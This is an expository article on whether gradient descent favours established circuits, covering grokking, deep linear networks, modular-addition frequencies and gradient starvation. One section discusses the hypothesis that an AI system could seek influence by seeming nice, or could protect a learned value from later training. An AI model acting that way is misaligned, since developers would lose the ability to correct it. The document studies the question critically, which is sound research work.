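# Rich-get-richer competition among circuits and learned values during gradient descent

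## What it would mean for circuits to compete during training

According to the rich-get-richer hypothesis, when two parts of a neural network would be equally useful, training does more to strengthen the one that already steers the network's behaviour. If so, small early differences could decide what the finished network does. Some AI safety researchers extend the idea to values. They suggest that an AI system that picks up a goal early in training might behave in ways that lead later training to reinforce it, which would make the goal hard for developers to remove.

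### A small network and how it learns

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained a small one. Its input is a row of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1. The right answer is always the product of the same three of these numbers, and the network has to learn which three. The network has 1,000 neurons between its input and output. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's output $f(x)$ is a weighted sum of the 1,000 neuron values, and its sign is the network's answer.

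Training starts from random weights and 1,000 solved examples. A loss function measures how wrong the network is. Here the loss on an example with right answer $y$ is $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$, which reaches zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change in each weight that would reduce the loss fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step that way, using 32 examples at a time. Merrill and colleagues added weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, so that only those the gradient keeps enlarging stay large.

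The network soon got all its training examples right while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. To see what had changed inside the network, Merrill and colleagues deleted neurons, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, and counted how many they had to keep for the answers to stay the same. Before the jump, they had to keep a large part of the network. Afterwards, they had to keep 6 neurons in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two.

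Those few neurons and their weights form a circuit, which is a set of weights inside a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. A few neurons are enough for this task, since Merrill and colleagues could write down by hand an 8-neuron and a 6-neuron network that multiply three signs, though they only speculate that training had found something similar. The term circuit owes much to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which traced through the weights of an image-recognition network how simple line and curve detectors feed more sophisticated curve detectors. Olah and colleagues called their general claims about circuits speculative, and they also reported neurons that do not fit this account so neatly, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The incumbent on a given set of inputs is the circuit that currently does most to produce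 the output.

### Why circuits can be said to compete

Circuits in one network share an output. In the parity network, $f(x)$ is simply the contribution of the 6 or 8 neurons plus the contribution of all the others. Networks that choose among several answers give each answer a raw score, called a logit, and then turn the scores into probabilities. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, model two circuits that add into the same logits:

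$$o(x) = w_G\, o_G(x) + w_M\, o_M(x)$$

Circuit $G$ has found the general rule, circuit $M$ has memorised the training examples, and $w_G$ and $w_M$ are their strengths.

Because the two circuits share an output, they also share an error signal. Both support the right answer on a training example. Under the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer, each circuit's strength gets a push proportional to $1 - p$, which depends on the two circuits' combined strength. With two possible answers, $1 - p$ is 0.5 at a combined strength of 0 and about 0.007 at a combined strength of 5. So a circuit that already handles an example leaves very little error for another to learn from. In the parity network, it leaves none once the network gets the example right by a margin of 1, because the loss is then exactly zero.

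None of this favours the leader yet. If gradient descent adjusts the two strengths directly, both receive the same increment: 4 and 1 become 5 and 2, and the ratio falls from 4 to 2.5. A lead that grows needs some further ingredient. (Varma and colleagues' simulation makes each strength the product of two trainable weights, and products behave differently.)

Under weight decay, circuits also in effect compete for weight. Training penalizes total weight, though it sets no fixed cap. With step size $\eta$ and decay strength $\alpha$, every step multiplies each weight by $1 - \eta\alpha$ before adding the gradient's contribution, so a weight that gets no contribution shrinks toward zero. If one circuit produces larger logits than another from the same amount of weight, gradient descent can lower the total loss by growing the more efficient circuit and letting the other shrink. Varma and colleagues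 describe this as weight being "reallocated" between them.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, measured how strong this squeeze can be in a network that learned addition modulo 31 (clock arithmetic with 31 hours). After training, about 84 of the 256 neurons in its first layer were nearly unused, with outgoing weights below a tenth of the layer's average. A neuron stayed in use when its learning signal was large relative to the decay. When the researchers rescaled the signals so that every neuron received the same amount, the effective number of neurons in use rose from about 154 to 254. Training loss hardly changed, and accuracy on new sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The uneven learning signal, rather than the demands of the task, had therefore concentrated the work in fewer neurons. This is close to a rich-get-richer effect among neurons, but the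 concentrated and spread-out networks carry out the same computation, so no circuit displaces a different one.

It is less clear whether the budget picture applies to large language models, because it comes from small networks that go over the same data thousands of times, whereas large language models see most of their data about once. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that weight decay helps these models by lowering training loss and making training more stable, not by limiting complexity. Weak circuits may therefore face much less pressure in these models.

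Rival circuits can also overlap. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models, to label handwritten characters. Early on, it copied the label shown beside a matching character in its input. Later it switched to a different strategy, choosing from the labels in its input the one that had been paired with that character throughout training. The second layer barely changed during the switch, and the new strategy reused it. In language models that had memorised noisy training examples, *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that the circuits for the general rule appear to be subsets of the circuits for memorised cases. When circuits overlap like this, strengthening one can also strengthen its rival.

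### Where the worry comes from

The safety version of the question draws heavily on *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He starts from patterns that tend to expand their own influence, such as organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Machine learning searches through many decision procedures and keeps refining the ones that score well. A procedure that seeks influence would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to get influence. If such behaviour survived training, he writes, it could become "extremely difficult to root out", because if systems that seem nice are given more influence, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for an influence-seeker.

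Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. He saw some reason for optimism because training modifies successful policies gradually, so a network might be doing roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to be useful. He also said that his concern doesn't depend on a detailed account of modern training. It could therefore still apply if training techniques change, but it leaves open whether gradient descent favours established circuits at all.

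Shard theory, a research programme on how reward shapes learned values, gives a more mechanical account. In David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), a baby happens to get a lollipop onto its tongue, and the brain's reward circuitry strengthens the computations that were just active. Those computations then steer the baby towards more lollipops, which strengthens them further.

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, state the common principle that training selects a pattern of computation to the extent that the pattern leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected. They define a pattern's influence as the degree to which it is counterfactually responsible for the system's actions, which suggests measuring influence by switching the pattern off and seeing how much the actions change. In a follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the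 behavioral selection model*, Mallen cautions that the model leaves out reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of an AI's motivations.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

"The strong get stronger" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

**Widening lead** means that the ratio between a stronger and a weaker circuit grows although both are equally useful. Growth in absolute size is not enough. If strengths of 4 and 2 double to 8 and 4, the gap has doubled, but the stronger circuit still supplies two thirds of the total. For strengths $a$ and $b$,

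$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{a}{b} = \frac{1}{a}\frac{da}{dt} - \frac{1}{b}\frac{db}{dt}$$

so the lead widens only while the stronger circuit grows by the larger percentage. Behaviour can mislead here. Suppose the two circuits support different answers and their strengths are logits. The odds in favour of the stronger one's answer are then $e^{a-b}$, and the same doubling takes them from about 7 to 1 up to about 55 to 1. The network's answers become far more one-sided while the ratio of strengths stays where it was.

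A photo classifier might have one circuit that recognises zebras by their stripes and another that recognises them by their outline, each of which is right on every training photo. During training, the stripe circuit's strength grows from 2 to 20 and the outline circuit's from 1 to 4. The stripe circuit goes from twice as strong to five times as strong, but the outline circuit has still quadrupled, so nothing has blocked it. If the trainers then add photos of striped sofas, the stripe circuit may well shrink, and the classifier doesn't control which photos it sees. The parity network is not an example of a widening lead, though it resembles one, because the winning neurons had about the same average size as the rest until shortly before the jump, and the two circuits were never equally useful.

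A **blocked rival** is a useful circuit that stays weak because another circuit already fits the data and leaves little error to learn from. When the lost signal concerns a feature, a property of the input that the network can use to predict the answer, this is usually called gradient starvation. Suppose a network has already learned a good grass detector and is then trained on photos of cows that all stand on grass. The error is near zero from the start, so the grass circuit and a faint circuit for cow shape both barely change, and the grass circuit keeps its lead without widening it. The grass circuit need not last, though. If the network later trains on photos of cows on beaches, the error returns and the shape circuit can grow.

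An incumbent circuit has a **lasting hold** when it keeps its place after the data or reward that favoured it has changed. For example, a chatbot might learn to answer in French whenever a message mentions Paris, and its developers might later train it to answer only in English, using messages that never mention Paris. If the French circuit stays inactive throughout and there is no weight decay, no gradient reaches it, so it survives without extending its lead, suppressing a rival or acting to preserve itself. This is the weak form of a lasting hold, because nothing tests the circuit; in the strong form, the circuit would survive training on data that contradict it. An incumbent can also fail without contradictory data. Varma and colleagues took a network that had grokked, trained it further on a much smaller set of examples, and found that it returned to memorising.

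**Self-protection** requires more of the network, because its behaviour has to affect its later training. The claim is that a learned value steers behaviour so that later training strengthens or spares that value. Udell's example is a student who turns down a top law school for fear that life there would strengthen an egoistic streak. The baby with the lollipop also counts, because self-protection doesn't require foresight. A household robot that has learned to value tidying might stay out of the kitchen, where its owners would reward it for cooking. The tidying value stays at the same strength, and the cooking circuit is weak because it lacks experience, although the kitchen would provide plenty of error to train it. If the owners carry the robot into the kitchen and cooking takes over within a week, the self-protection was real but temporary.

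Christiano's worry concerns a lasting hold, with self-protection as its cause. It would stand even if no circuit ever gained a widening lead from gradient descent, and a proof that leads do widen would not by itself support it. Each claim needs its own experiment:

| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Widening lead | The ratio of strengths rises between two equally useful circuits, and giving the other one the head start reverses which pulls away | The ratio stays flat or falls while both circuits grow |
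| Blocked rival | The rival stays weak beside the incumbent but grows on the same data once experimenters disable the incumbent | The rival grows anyway, or stays just as weak with the incumbent gone |
| Lasting hold | Long after the change, the network still relies on the old circuit where a fresh network trained only on the new data does not | Further training brings the network into line with the fresh one |
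| Self-protection | The value alters its own training data or reward, and weakens faster when experimenters cut that link and keep the rest of training the same | The value survives equally well with the link cut |

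## Why a stronger circuit can grow faster

When gradient descent adjusts two circuits' strengths directly, the stronger circuit's relative lead shrinks. In most networks, though, a signal passes through weights in successive layers, so a circuit's strength is the product of those weights rather than a single adjustable number. This multiplication can favour the stronger circuit, and how much it does depends on the number of weights multiplied.

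### Weights that scale each other's gradients

Take a path with two weights, so that its output is $u = w_1 w_2$. The target is $y$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(y-u)^2$, and $E = y - u$ is the error that remains. With step size $\eta$, gradient descent makes the changes

$$\Delta w_1 = \eta E\, w_2, \qquad \Delta w_2 = \eta E\, w_1$$

Each weight's change is proportional to the other weight. For the same error, each weight changes ten times as much when both are 0.1 as when both are 0.01. With three weights, each change is proportional to the product of the other two ($\Delta w_1 = \eta E\, w_2 w_3$), so it is a hundred times as large at 0.1 as at 0.01. If all the weights are zero, none of them gets any gradient.

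This snowballing is one explanation for why the training loss often barely moves for a long time and then drops suddenly. Some computations work only when several parts are right at once. For example, an attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a transformer's input, depends on four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies and where the copy goes. If one matrix is far off, the head is of little use, and the other three receive little gradient. When one matrix improves, the gradient for the others gets stronger.

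A smaller example shows the stages. Suppose a network has to learn a table of numbers that is the product of two target vectors, $c\,d^\top$, and represents it as the product of two learned vectors, $x\,y^\top$. Under squared error, and with very small steps, $x$ changes as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (d \cdot y)\,c - |y|^2 x$$

The first term moves $x$ towards its target $c$, at a speed set by how much $y$ already overlaps with its target $d$. The second term shrinks $x$ as a whole. Random vectors in many dimensions hardly overlap with anything, so early training mostly removes the wrong parts of $x$ and $y$, which lowers the loss a little. The loss then plateaus while the small correct parts make each other grow. It falls quickly only when those parts are large enough to dominate.

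A sudden drop in the loss is not evidence that one circuit is increasing its lead over another. A circuit with no competitor would produce the same curve, and two competing circuits can both grow faster while the ratio of their strengths stays the same.

### An illustration with two circuits

In this illustrative calculation, two equally useful circuits have strengths $a_1 = 0.02$ and $a_2 = 0.01$. The model adds their outputs, the target for the sum is 1, and training takes very small steps. Both circuits receive the same error $E$.

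If each circuit's output is $a$, then $da/dt = E$ for both, so the difference of 0.01 never changes and the circuits finish at 0.505 and 0.495.

If the output is $a^2$, as when a circuit consists of two weights of equal size, then $da/dt = 2aE$. The stronger circuit grows faster in absolute terms, but both grow at the same percentage rate, $2E$. Their strengths stay in a 2 to 1 ratio, and the outputs finish at 0.8 and 0.2.

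If the output is $a^3$, then $da/dt = 3a^2E$, and the percentage growth rate is $3aE$, which is proportional to the circuit's strength $a$. Dividing both sides of the equation for $da/dt$ by $a^2$ shows that $1/a$ falls at the same rate in both circuits, so $1/a_1 - 1/a_2$ keeps its starting value of $50 - 100 = -50$. When $a_1$ is near 1, $1/a_2$ is still about 51, so the second circuit has a strength of about 0.0196 and an output below 0.00001.

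| Output of each circuit | Outputs at the start | What stays constant | Outputs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.02 and 0.01 | $a_1 - a_2$ | 0.505 and 0.495 |
| $a^2$ | 0.0004 and 0.0001 | $a_1 / a_2$ | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| $a^3$ | 0.000008 and 0.000001 | $1/a_1 - 1/a_2$ | 0.99999 and 0.0000075 |

The lead widens only between the cubed circuits. The weaker one also grew, nearly doubling in strength while the stronger one grew fiftyfold. It stopped growing because the stronger one had eliminated the error. On its own, the weaker circuit would have reached the target too, in about twice the time.

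The same strengths give starting outputs of 2 to 1, 4 to 1 and 8 to 1, but this difference doesn't affect the comparison much. If the starting outputs are 0.000002 and 0.000001 in every case, the squared circuits finish at two thirds and one third, and the weaker cubed circuit still finishes at only about 0.0001.

The loss function doesn't matter much either, since the three constants hold whenever both circuits receive the same error signal. Under the usual classification loss, outputs can keep growing for as long as training lasts, but the weaker cubed circuit could never get past a strength of 0.02, because $1/a_2$ always exceeds $1/a_1$ by 50.

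Suppose weight decay shrinks every strength at a percentage rate $\lambda$. The circuits with output $a$ then drift towards equality, while the squared circuits keep their 2 to 1 ratio. The leading cubed circuit settles where its percentage growth rate $3a_1E$ equals $\lambda$. At that level of error, the weaker circuit's growth rate is below $\lambda$, so its strength decays to zero.

So whether a lead widens depends on the architecture. Two weights in a row are the borderline case, and Varma and colleagues used two weights per circuit in their simulation of generalising and memorising circuits. One circuit's lead over an equally efficient one would not have widened by itself in that simulation, so one circuit had to be more efficient.

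### The same growth law in deep linear networks

The growth law behind this illustration comes from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studies deep linear networks, whose neurons only compute weighted sums. Such a network can represent only what a single layer can, but its layers' weights multiply together, which makes its learning nonlinear. The equations for that learning can still be solved exactly.

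Saxe and colleagues split a task into independent pairs, each consisting of a pattern in the inputs and the pattern in the outputs that goes with it. Let $s$ be the strength of such a link in the data and $u$ its strength in the network so far. If the network has $n$ weight matrices and they all start with the same small strength, then

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = n\, u^{\,2 - 2/n}\,(s - u)$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. Setting $n$ to 1, 2 and 3 gives the three cases of the illustration, apart from a constant factor in speed. Dividing by $u$ gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to $u^{1-2/n}(s-u)$. For two links competing for the same remaining error, this rate favours the weaker one when $n = 1$, neither when $n = 2$, and the stronger one for every larger $n$.

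For two matrices, the solution is an S-shaped curve:

$$u(t) = \frac{s\, e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

With $s = \tau = 1$ and a starting strength $u_0$ of 0.0001, the network takes 3.5 units of time to learn the first 10% of the link and another 2.2 to go from 10% to 90%. Making the starting strength a hundred times smaller adds 2.3 units to the first stage, but the second still takes 2.2. Adding a third matrix delays learning much more. If every weight starts at 0.01, a network with two matrices learns half the link in 4.6 units, while one with three takes about 99.

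Saxe and colleagues tested the theory by training networks on 32 input patterns, each paired with a list of 1,000 features. The formula roughly predicted the learning curves of linear networks that started from small random weights, and those of a network with tanh neurons, whose response flattens out for large inputs. The researchers warned that the tanh result probably depends on the problem, and that their solutions should become less accurate once a network leaves the range in which its neurons respond almost linearly.

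This theory does not fully support the claim about rivals, because each link in Saxe and colleagues' networks has its own target $s$. A strong link is learned sooner than a weak one, but both are eventually learned. The full equations contain a competitive term that pushes the weights of different links apart until they no longer overlap, but the exact solutions assume that this has already happened. One circuit can take over another's work only if both could do the same job.

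### Parallel pathways and the size of the step

Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022), in *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, studied networks whose output is the sum of parallel pathways, each a chain of layers that could learn any feature. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Restores Symmetry in Deep Linear Networks*, summarise the finding as "winner-takes-all". In the limit of infinitely small steps, tiny differences between pathways at the start are enough for each feature to end up in a single pathway.

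*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) provides similar evidence. When one of two pathways had a temporary deficit early in training, the other ended up with more of the feature, and this effect grew as depth increased from 2 to 13. The growth law predicts this because each extra layer makes the percentage growth rate depend more steeply on strength.

A difference in depth alone can also give one pathway an early lead. If two pathways have the same output of 0.001, but one has three layers and the other seven, the shorter one grows about six times as fast according to Saxe and colleagues' formula.

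But real training takes finite steps, and Kim and Lee found that large steps can undo the takeover. Their argument uses sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around a solution. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ can settle only where the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, because anywhere sharper, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last. For pathways of $L$ layers and a feature of strength $\sigma$, a solution that puts the whole feature into one pathway has a sharpness of $L\sigma^{2-2/L}$. Splitting the feature evenly over $H$ pathways multiplies this by $H^{2/L - 1}$, which lowers the sharpness when $L$ is more than 2.

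With two pathways of three layers and a target of 1, the sharpness is 3 for the one-sided solution and about 2.4 for the even split, so the one-sided solution is stable only for step sizes below 0.67, while the even split is stable up to 0.84. At a step size of 0.75, training can't stay at the one-sided solution. According to Kim and Lee's account, it should settle at a partial split of roughly 0.86 to 0.14.

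In Kim and Lee's simulations, one pathway pulled ahead early on, while all strengths were small, as the theory of small steps predicts. When that pathway approached the target, the sharpness passed $2/\eta$ and the output began to oscillate around the right value. These oscillations gradually moved strength from the leading pathway to the other, reducing its lead. This happened in linear networks with 20 layers and in a small tanh network with two three-layer pathways. Large steps also overrode the advantage of shorter pathways.

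This matters because ordinary training often runs at about the largest stable step size, a regime called the edge of stability. But the rebalancing affects only the strongest features, because only their one-sided solutions are too sharp for the step size. Weaker features in the same network could each remain in a single pathway.

One formula in Kim and Lee's paper overstates the early effect by giving the ratio of two pathways' growth rates as the ratio of their strengths raised to the power $L - 1$. That exponent is right for the individual weights in each pathway. For the pathways' outputs, Saxe and colleagues' equation gives $2 - 2/L$, which is always below 2. The qualitative result is the same, but a very deep pathway with twice the output of another grows about four times as fast, rather than thousands of times as fast.

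### Circles that survive

In a linear network, the experimenter makes the competing pathways equally useful. Equally useful rivals can also arise without being designed, as they do when a network learns addition on a clock. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. The network represents each hour as a list of 128 adjustable numbers, called its embedding, and passes two embeddings through two layers of 100 neurons.

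Trained networks arrange the hours in circles. In a circle of frequency $k$, hour $t$ sits at the angle $2\pi k t/59$. At frequency 1 the circle is an ordinary clock face, and at frequency 2 the hours in order go around it twice. Because 59 is prime, renumbering the hours can turn any of the 29 circles into any other while keeping every sum correct. So no circle is better than another, except by chance, depending on which sums are in the training set.

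A random embedding contains all 29 frequencies at roughly similar strengths, but usually only three to five remain after training. Ding and colleagues call a frequency's strength its signal. To test whether the initial signal affects which frequencies survive, they trained from each of 10 random embeddings 50 times, with new random neurons and a new choice of training sums each time. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85.

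The correlation could have some other cause, so they also made one frequency in an embedding stronger or weaker, left the rest alone and trained as usual. A frequency that started far above the others survived nearly every time, and one that started far below them rarely did. This comes close to the decisive test for a widening lead, which is to give another circuit the head start and see whether the winner changes. However, they recorded which frequencies survived rather than how the ratio between two of them changed.

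The head start also worked differently than in the illustration. Ding and colleagues used strong weight decay, and all the signals fell at first, but those of the eventual winners fell more slowly. Frequencies with a better initial gradient, measured as the change in signal over the first few steps, tended to shrink less.

A simple classifier using both the initial signal and the initial gradient distinguished survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy. This number is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the cases were survivors. If three to five of the 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none do is right for 83% to 90% of them. The intervention is much better evidence than the classifier's accuracy.

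A large head start did not always determine which frequencies survived. In one experiment, Ding and colleagues gave two frequencies a sizeable signal and set all the others to one millionth. The stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes built up one of the near-zero frequencies instead of the second. Because these frequencies started near zero rather than fading during training, the experiment doesn't show that a circuit can recover after losing the competition.

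One reason may be that circles depend on each other. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one circle from a network, it could no longer add. With two it still made considerable errors, and with three the error was close to zero. But two can be enough if the network is trained with them from the start. The researchers trained a network normally, noted which two frequencies ended up strongest, and started again from the same embedding with only those two. The new network learned the task almost perfectly with two circles. A network that started with two random frequencies struggled and ended with at least three. One that started with only its best frequency built up others and finished with four. The competition therefore has to leave more than one circle, since one is not enough for the task.

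The losing frequencies die out mainly because of weight decay. In runs without it, all the frequencies survived and the network failed to generalise. As Ding and colleagues increased it from zero, the number of surviving frequencies gradually fell. In the standard runs, the gradient reaching the embedding had become negligible after about 1,000 of the 30,000 steps, and from then on the signals changed mainly through weight decay.

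Ding and colleagues also fitted equations in which each frequency's growth depends on the current size of all the others. A linear version fit the first 1,000 steps well. In it, some pairs of frequencies appeared to speed up each other's growth, and others to slow it. But the 29 curves all rise or fall together, so a good fit is weak evidence that any one frequency affects another.

### A race inside each neuron

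In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the gradient to derive how frequencies grow. Their clock has 23 hours, and their network has a single layer of 512 neurons. Each neuron has one incoming weight for every hour and one outgoing weight for every possible answer. Before training, a neuron's weights plotted against the hours form a random mixture of 11 waves, one for each frequency. After training, nearly every neuron's weights form a single wave.

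For a given neuron and frequency, let $\alpha$ be the height of the wave in the incoming weights and $\beta$ its height in the outgoing weights. The position of a wave's peak is its phase. A neuron helps with addition when the phase of its outgoing wave is twice that of its incoming wave, and $D$ is the angle by which it misses this. For neurons that square their input, and on a clock with $p$ hours, He and colleagues found that early in training

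$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D, \qquad \frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

In the first two equations, each wave's growth depends on how large the waves already are and how well their phases match. If the phase mismatch exceeds a quarter turn, $\cos D$ is negative and the waves shrink. The third equation shows that the mismatch closes faster when the waves are larger. Larger waves therefore align sooner, which speeds up their growth further. He et al. call this feedback a "larger-grows-faster" loop.

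The loop is another form of the illustration's cubed case. A neuron that squares its input contributes an amount proportional to $\alpha^2\beta$, a product of three factors. The first two equations keep $\alpha^2 - 2\beta^2$ constant, so once the waves are much larger than at the start, $\alpha^2$ is close to $2\beta^2$. With the phases aligned, this gives $d\beta/dt \approx 2p\beta^2$. Each frequency's $1/\beta$ then falls at the same constant rate, so the frequency that is ahead can grow to many times its size while the others barely grow.

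He and colleagues also proved that if all frequencies in a neuron start at exactly the same small height $\kappa$, then with high probability the one with the smallest initial phase error comes to dominate, in a time roughly proportional to $\log p/(p\kappa)$. Because the starting heights are equal, the proof covers a head start in alignment but not in size. The evidence for a head start in size consists of the equations and of simulations in which waves that began larger and better aligned were larger after 10,000 steps.

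In the equations for this early phase, no frequency's growth depends on the size of another. This is because all the weights are still tiny, so the network gives each of the 23 answers almost the same probability, and its error is the same whichever frequency is largest. The fastest-growing frequencies do not suppress the others, which would grow exactly as before if the two fastest were removed.

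Multiplicative growth gives the dominant frequency its lead, and weight decay later eliminates the others. In a separate run, He and colleagues trained on three quarters of the sums with strong weight decay. While the network memorised its examples, all the frequencies in a neuron grew, at different rates. Afterwards the dominant frequency kept growing and weight decay pruned the rest. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that every frequency survives without weight decay.

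Most practical networks use ReLU neurons, like those in the parity network, rather than squared neurons. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights doubles its output instead of quadrupling it, so its contribution is proportional to $\alpha\beta$, a product of two factors. Going by the illustration, ReLU neurons should keep roughly the ratios they start with, while the ratios between squared neurons should grow.

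He and colleagues observed something close to that. With squared neurons, a few whose phases happened to be well aligned outgrew the rest and dominated the output, and training was often unstable. With ReLU neurons, the waves reached nearly the same height in all 512 neurons. Counting factors doesn't explain why a single frequency still came to dominate each ReLU neuron. For ReLU, He and colleagues analysed only neurons that already have a single frequency. In these, the gradient leaks slightly into multiples of that frequency, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the multiple.

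### Lottery tickets

He and colleagues describe the race within a neuron as a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting height and phase. The name refers to Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's 2019 lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains, from the start, small subnetworks that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone.

Ding and colleagues' experiment with the two strongest frequencies is close to a test of the lottery ticket hypothesis, and the reduced network learned even faster than the full one. Researchers normally find a winning ticket by training the full network and seeing which weights end up large. Ding and colleagues go further than the original work by identifying likely winners before training, which is possible because circles can be defined mathematically in advance and their initial signals indicate which are likely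 to win.

The hypothesis says that a certain subnetwork is sufficient, which could be true even if nothing else in the network shrank or fell behind. It therefore doesn't imply that one subnetwork's lead widens, or that training will concentrate the computation in one subnetwork. Kim and Lee suggest that large steps spread features over parallel pathways and so may change which subnetworks emerge, but they leave that question open.

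### How much depends on a small start

All the extreme results above require circuits that start out tiny. Suppose the two cubed circuits begin at 0.8 and 0.4 instead of 0.02 and 0.01. The ratio of strengths is again 2 to 1, but the ratio of outputs only grows from 8 to 1 to about 11 to 1, because the stronger circuit has little room left to grow. He and colleagues' equations likewise hold only while the network's answers are still close to uniform. A widening lead is therefore most plausible early in training, or for circuits that begin to form later from almost nothing.

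The derivations assume plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam or a related optimiser, which divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. In the ideal case, every weight then moves at the same speed however large its gradient is. The cubed circuits that started at 0.02 and 0.01 would gain strength at the same rate and finish with outputs of about 0.51 and 0.49. He and colleagues also note that normalising the gradient can stop a few squared neurons from dominating. But Adam rescales individual weights, so it does less to stop one circuit from dominating others that share its weights. The frequencies inside a neuron are spread over the same weights, and neurons in He and colleagues' ReLU networks still settled on one frequency each, even though the networks were trained with a version of Adam.

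The number of factors in a large model's circuit is also hard to determine. A transformer adds each layer's output to a running total, so a circuit may pass through only two or three of the model's many layers, and we can't infer the number of factors from the model's depth. Circuits may also differ in usefulness. On a clock with a prime number of hours, symmetry makes them equally useful, but two circuits in a language model will rarely be exact substitutes, and one may grow faster because it is more useful. Ding and colleagues say that extending their analysis to more general models remains a challenge, and Kim and Lee leave attention heads to future work.

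When a finished model is trained further, a new circuit can stay weak because an established one has left it little error to learn from. Suppose an established cubed circuit has a strength of 0.9 and an equally useful new one starts at 0.01. By the time the error is gone, the ratio between their strengths has risen only from 90 to about 100, but the new circuit's output is still one millionth.

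## Gradient starvation, or how a learned feature blocks others

An established circuit can block a new one even in a network where no weights multiply each other. The cause is gradient starvation, the loss of training signal once the network's answers are right.

### How confidence shrinks the gradient

Suppose a network has to choose between two answers, and its output $f(x)$ is positive for one and negative for the other. Write the right answer $y$ as +1 or −1. The margin $m = y f(x)$ is then positive when the network is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The usual loss $-\log p$, called cross-entropy, becomes $L = \log(1 + e^{-m})$, and it pushes each weight $w$ by an amount proportional to

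$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial w}$$

The signal a weight gets from an example is the product of two factors: the probability that the network still gives to the wrong answer, which is the same for every weight, and how much the weight could improve the margin. The probability falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If one feature has already brought an example to a margin of 5, a second feature in that example therefore gets about 1/75 of the signal it would have got at the start.

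The delay is even longer because the gradient keeps shrinking. Suppose the margin is the sum of two features' strengths, and gradient descent adjusts these strengths directly. A feature on its own grows from 0 to 1 in 2.7 units of time. If the other feature already has a strength of 5, the same growth takes 475 units.

The established feature gets the same weak signal and grows only from 5 to 6 during those 475 units, so its relative lead shrinks. Gradient starvation therefore favors the feature learned first, but it doesn't make that feature grow faster as it gets stronger. A lead widens only when there is another mechanism, such as the multiplication in the cubed circuits.

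The probability of the wrong answer varies between examples. An example that the established feature gets wrong still produces a strong gradient, so the feature fully blocks others only if it works on nearly all the training data. Developers may be able to use this effect deliberately. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for an unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, may work partly because the request already accounts for the behaviour and leaves little error to learn from.

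### Frequent features and rare ones

The term comes from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They considered a class whose examples all contain one feature, while only a fraction $q$ also contain a second. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class with certainty. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a probability of at least $1-\delta$. They proved that an example containing only the rare feature then gets a probability of at most

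$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-q \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}}$$

If a tenth of the examples contain the rare feature and training continues until confidence reaches 99.99%, this limit is 72%. If only one in a hundred contains it, the limit is 52%, barely above chance.

However, the 72% reflects the feature's rarity as well as starvation. A feature that appears in a tenth of the examples would get a tenth of the updates even if the error never shrank, and this alone would limit the network to about 72%. The shrinking error lowers the figure further. The limit also rises during training and is 61% when the network reaches 99% confidence. The proof also makes strong assumptions, including that the two classes activate different neurons from the start.

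Tachet des Combes and colleagues then tested the idea on photos of cats and dogs, brightening every dog picture and darkening every cat picture. The trained network correctly classified 100% of new pictures altered in the same way but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that brightness had starved all the features of the animals. But brightness is also much easier to detect than whiskers, so simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple features first, predicts the same result. The low accuracy also doesn't rule out that the network learned to detect whiskers but gave them too little weight to affect its answers.

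### Strong features and weak ones

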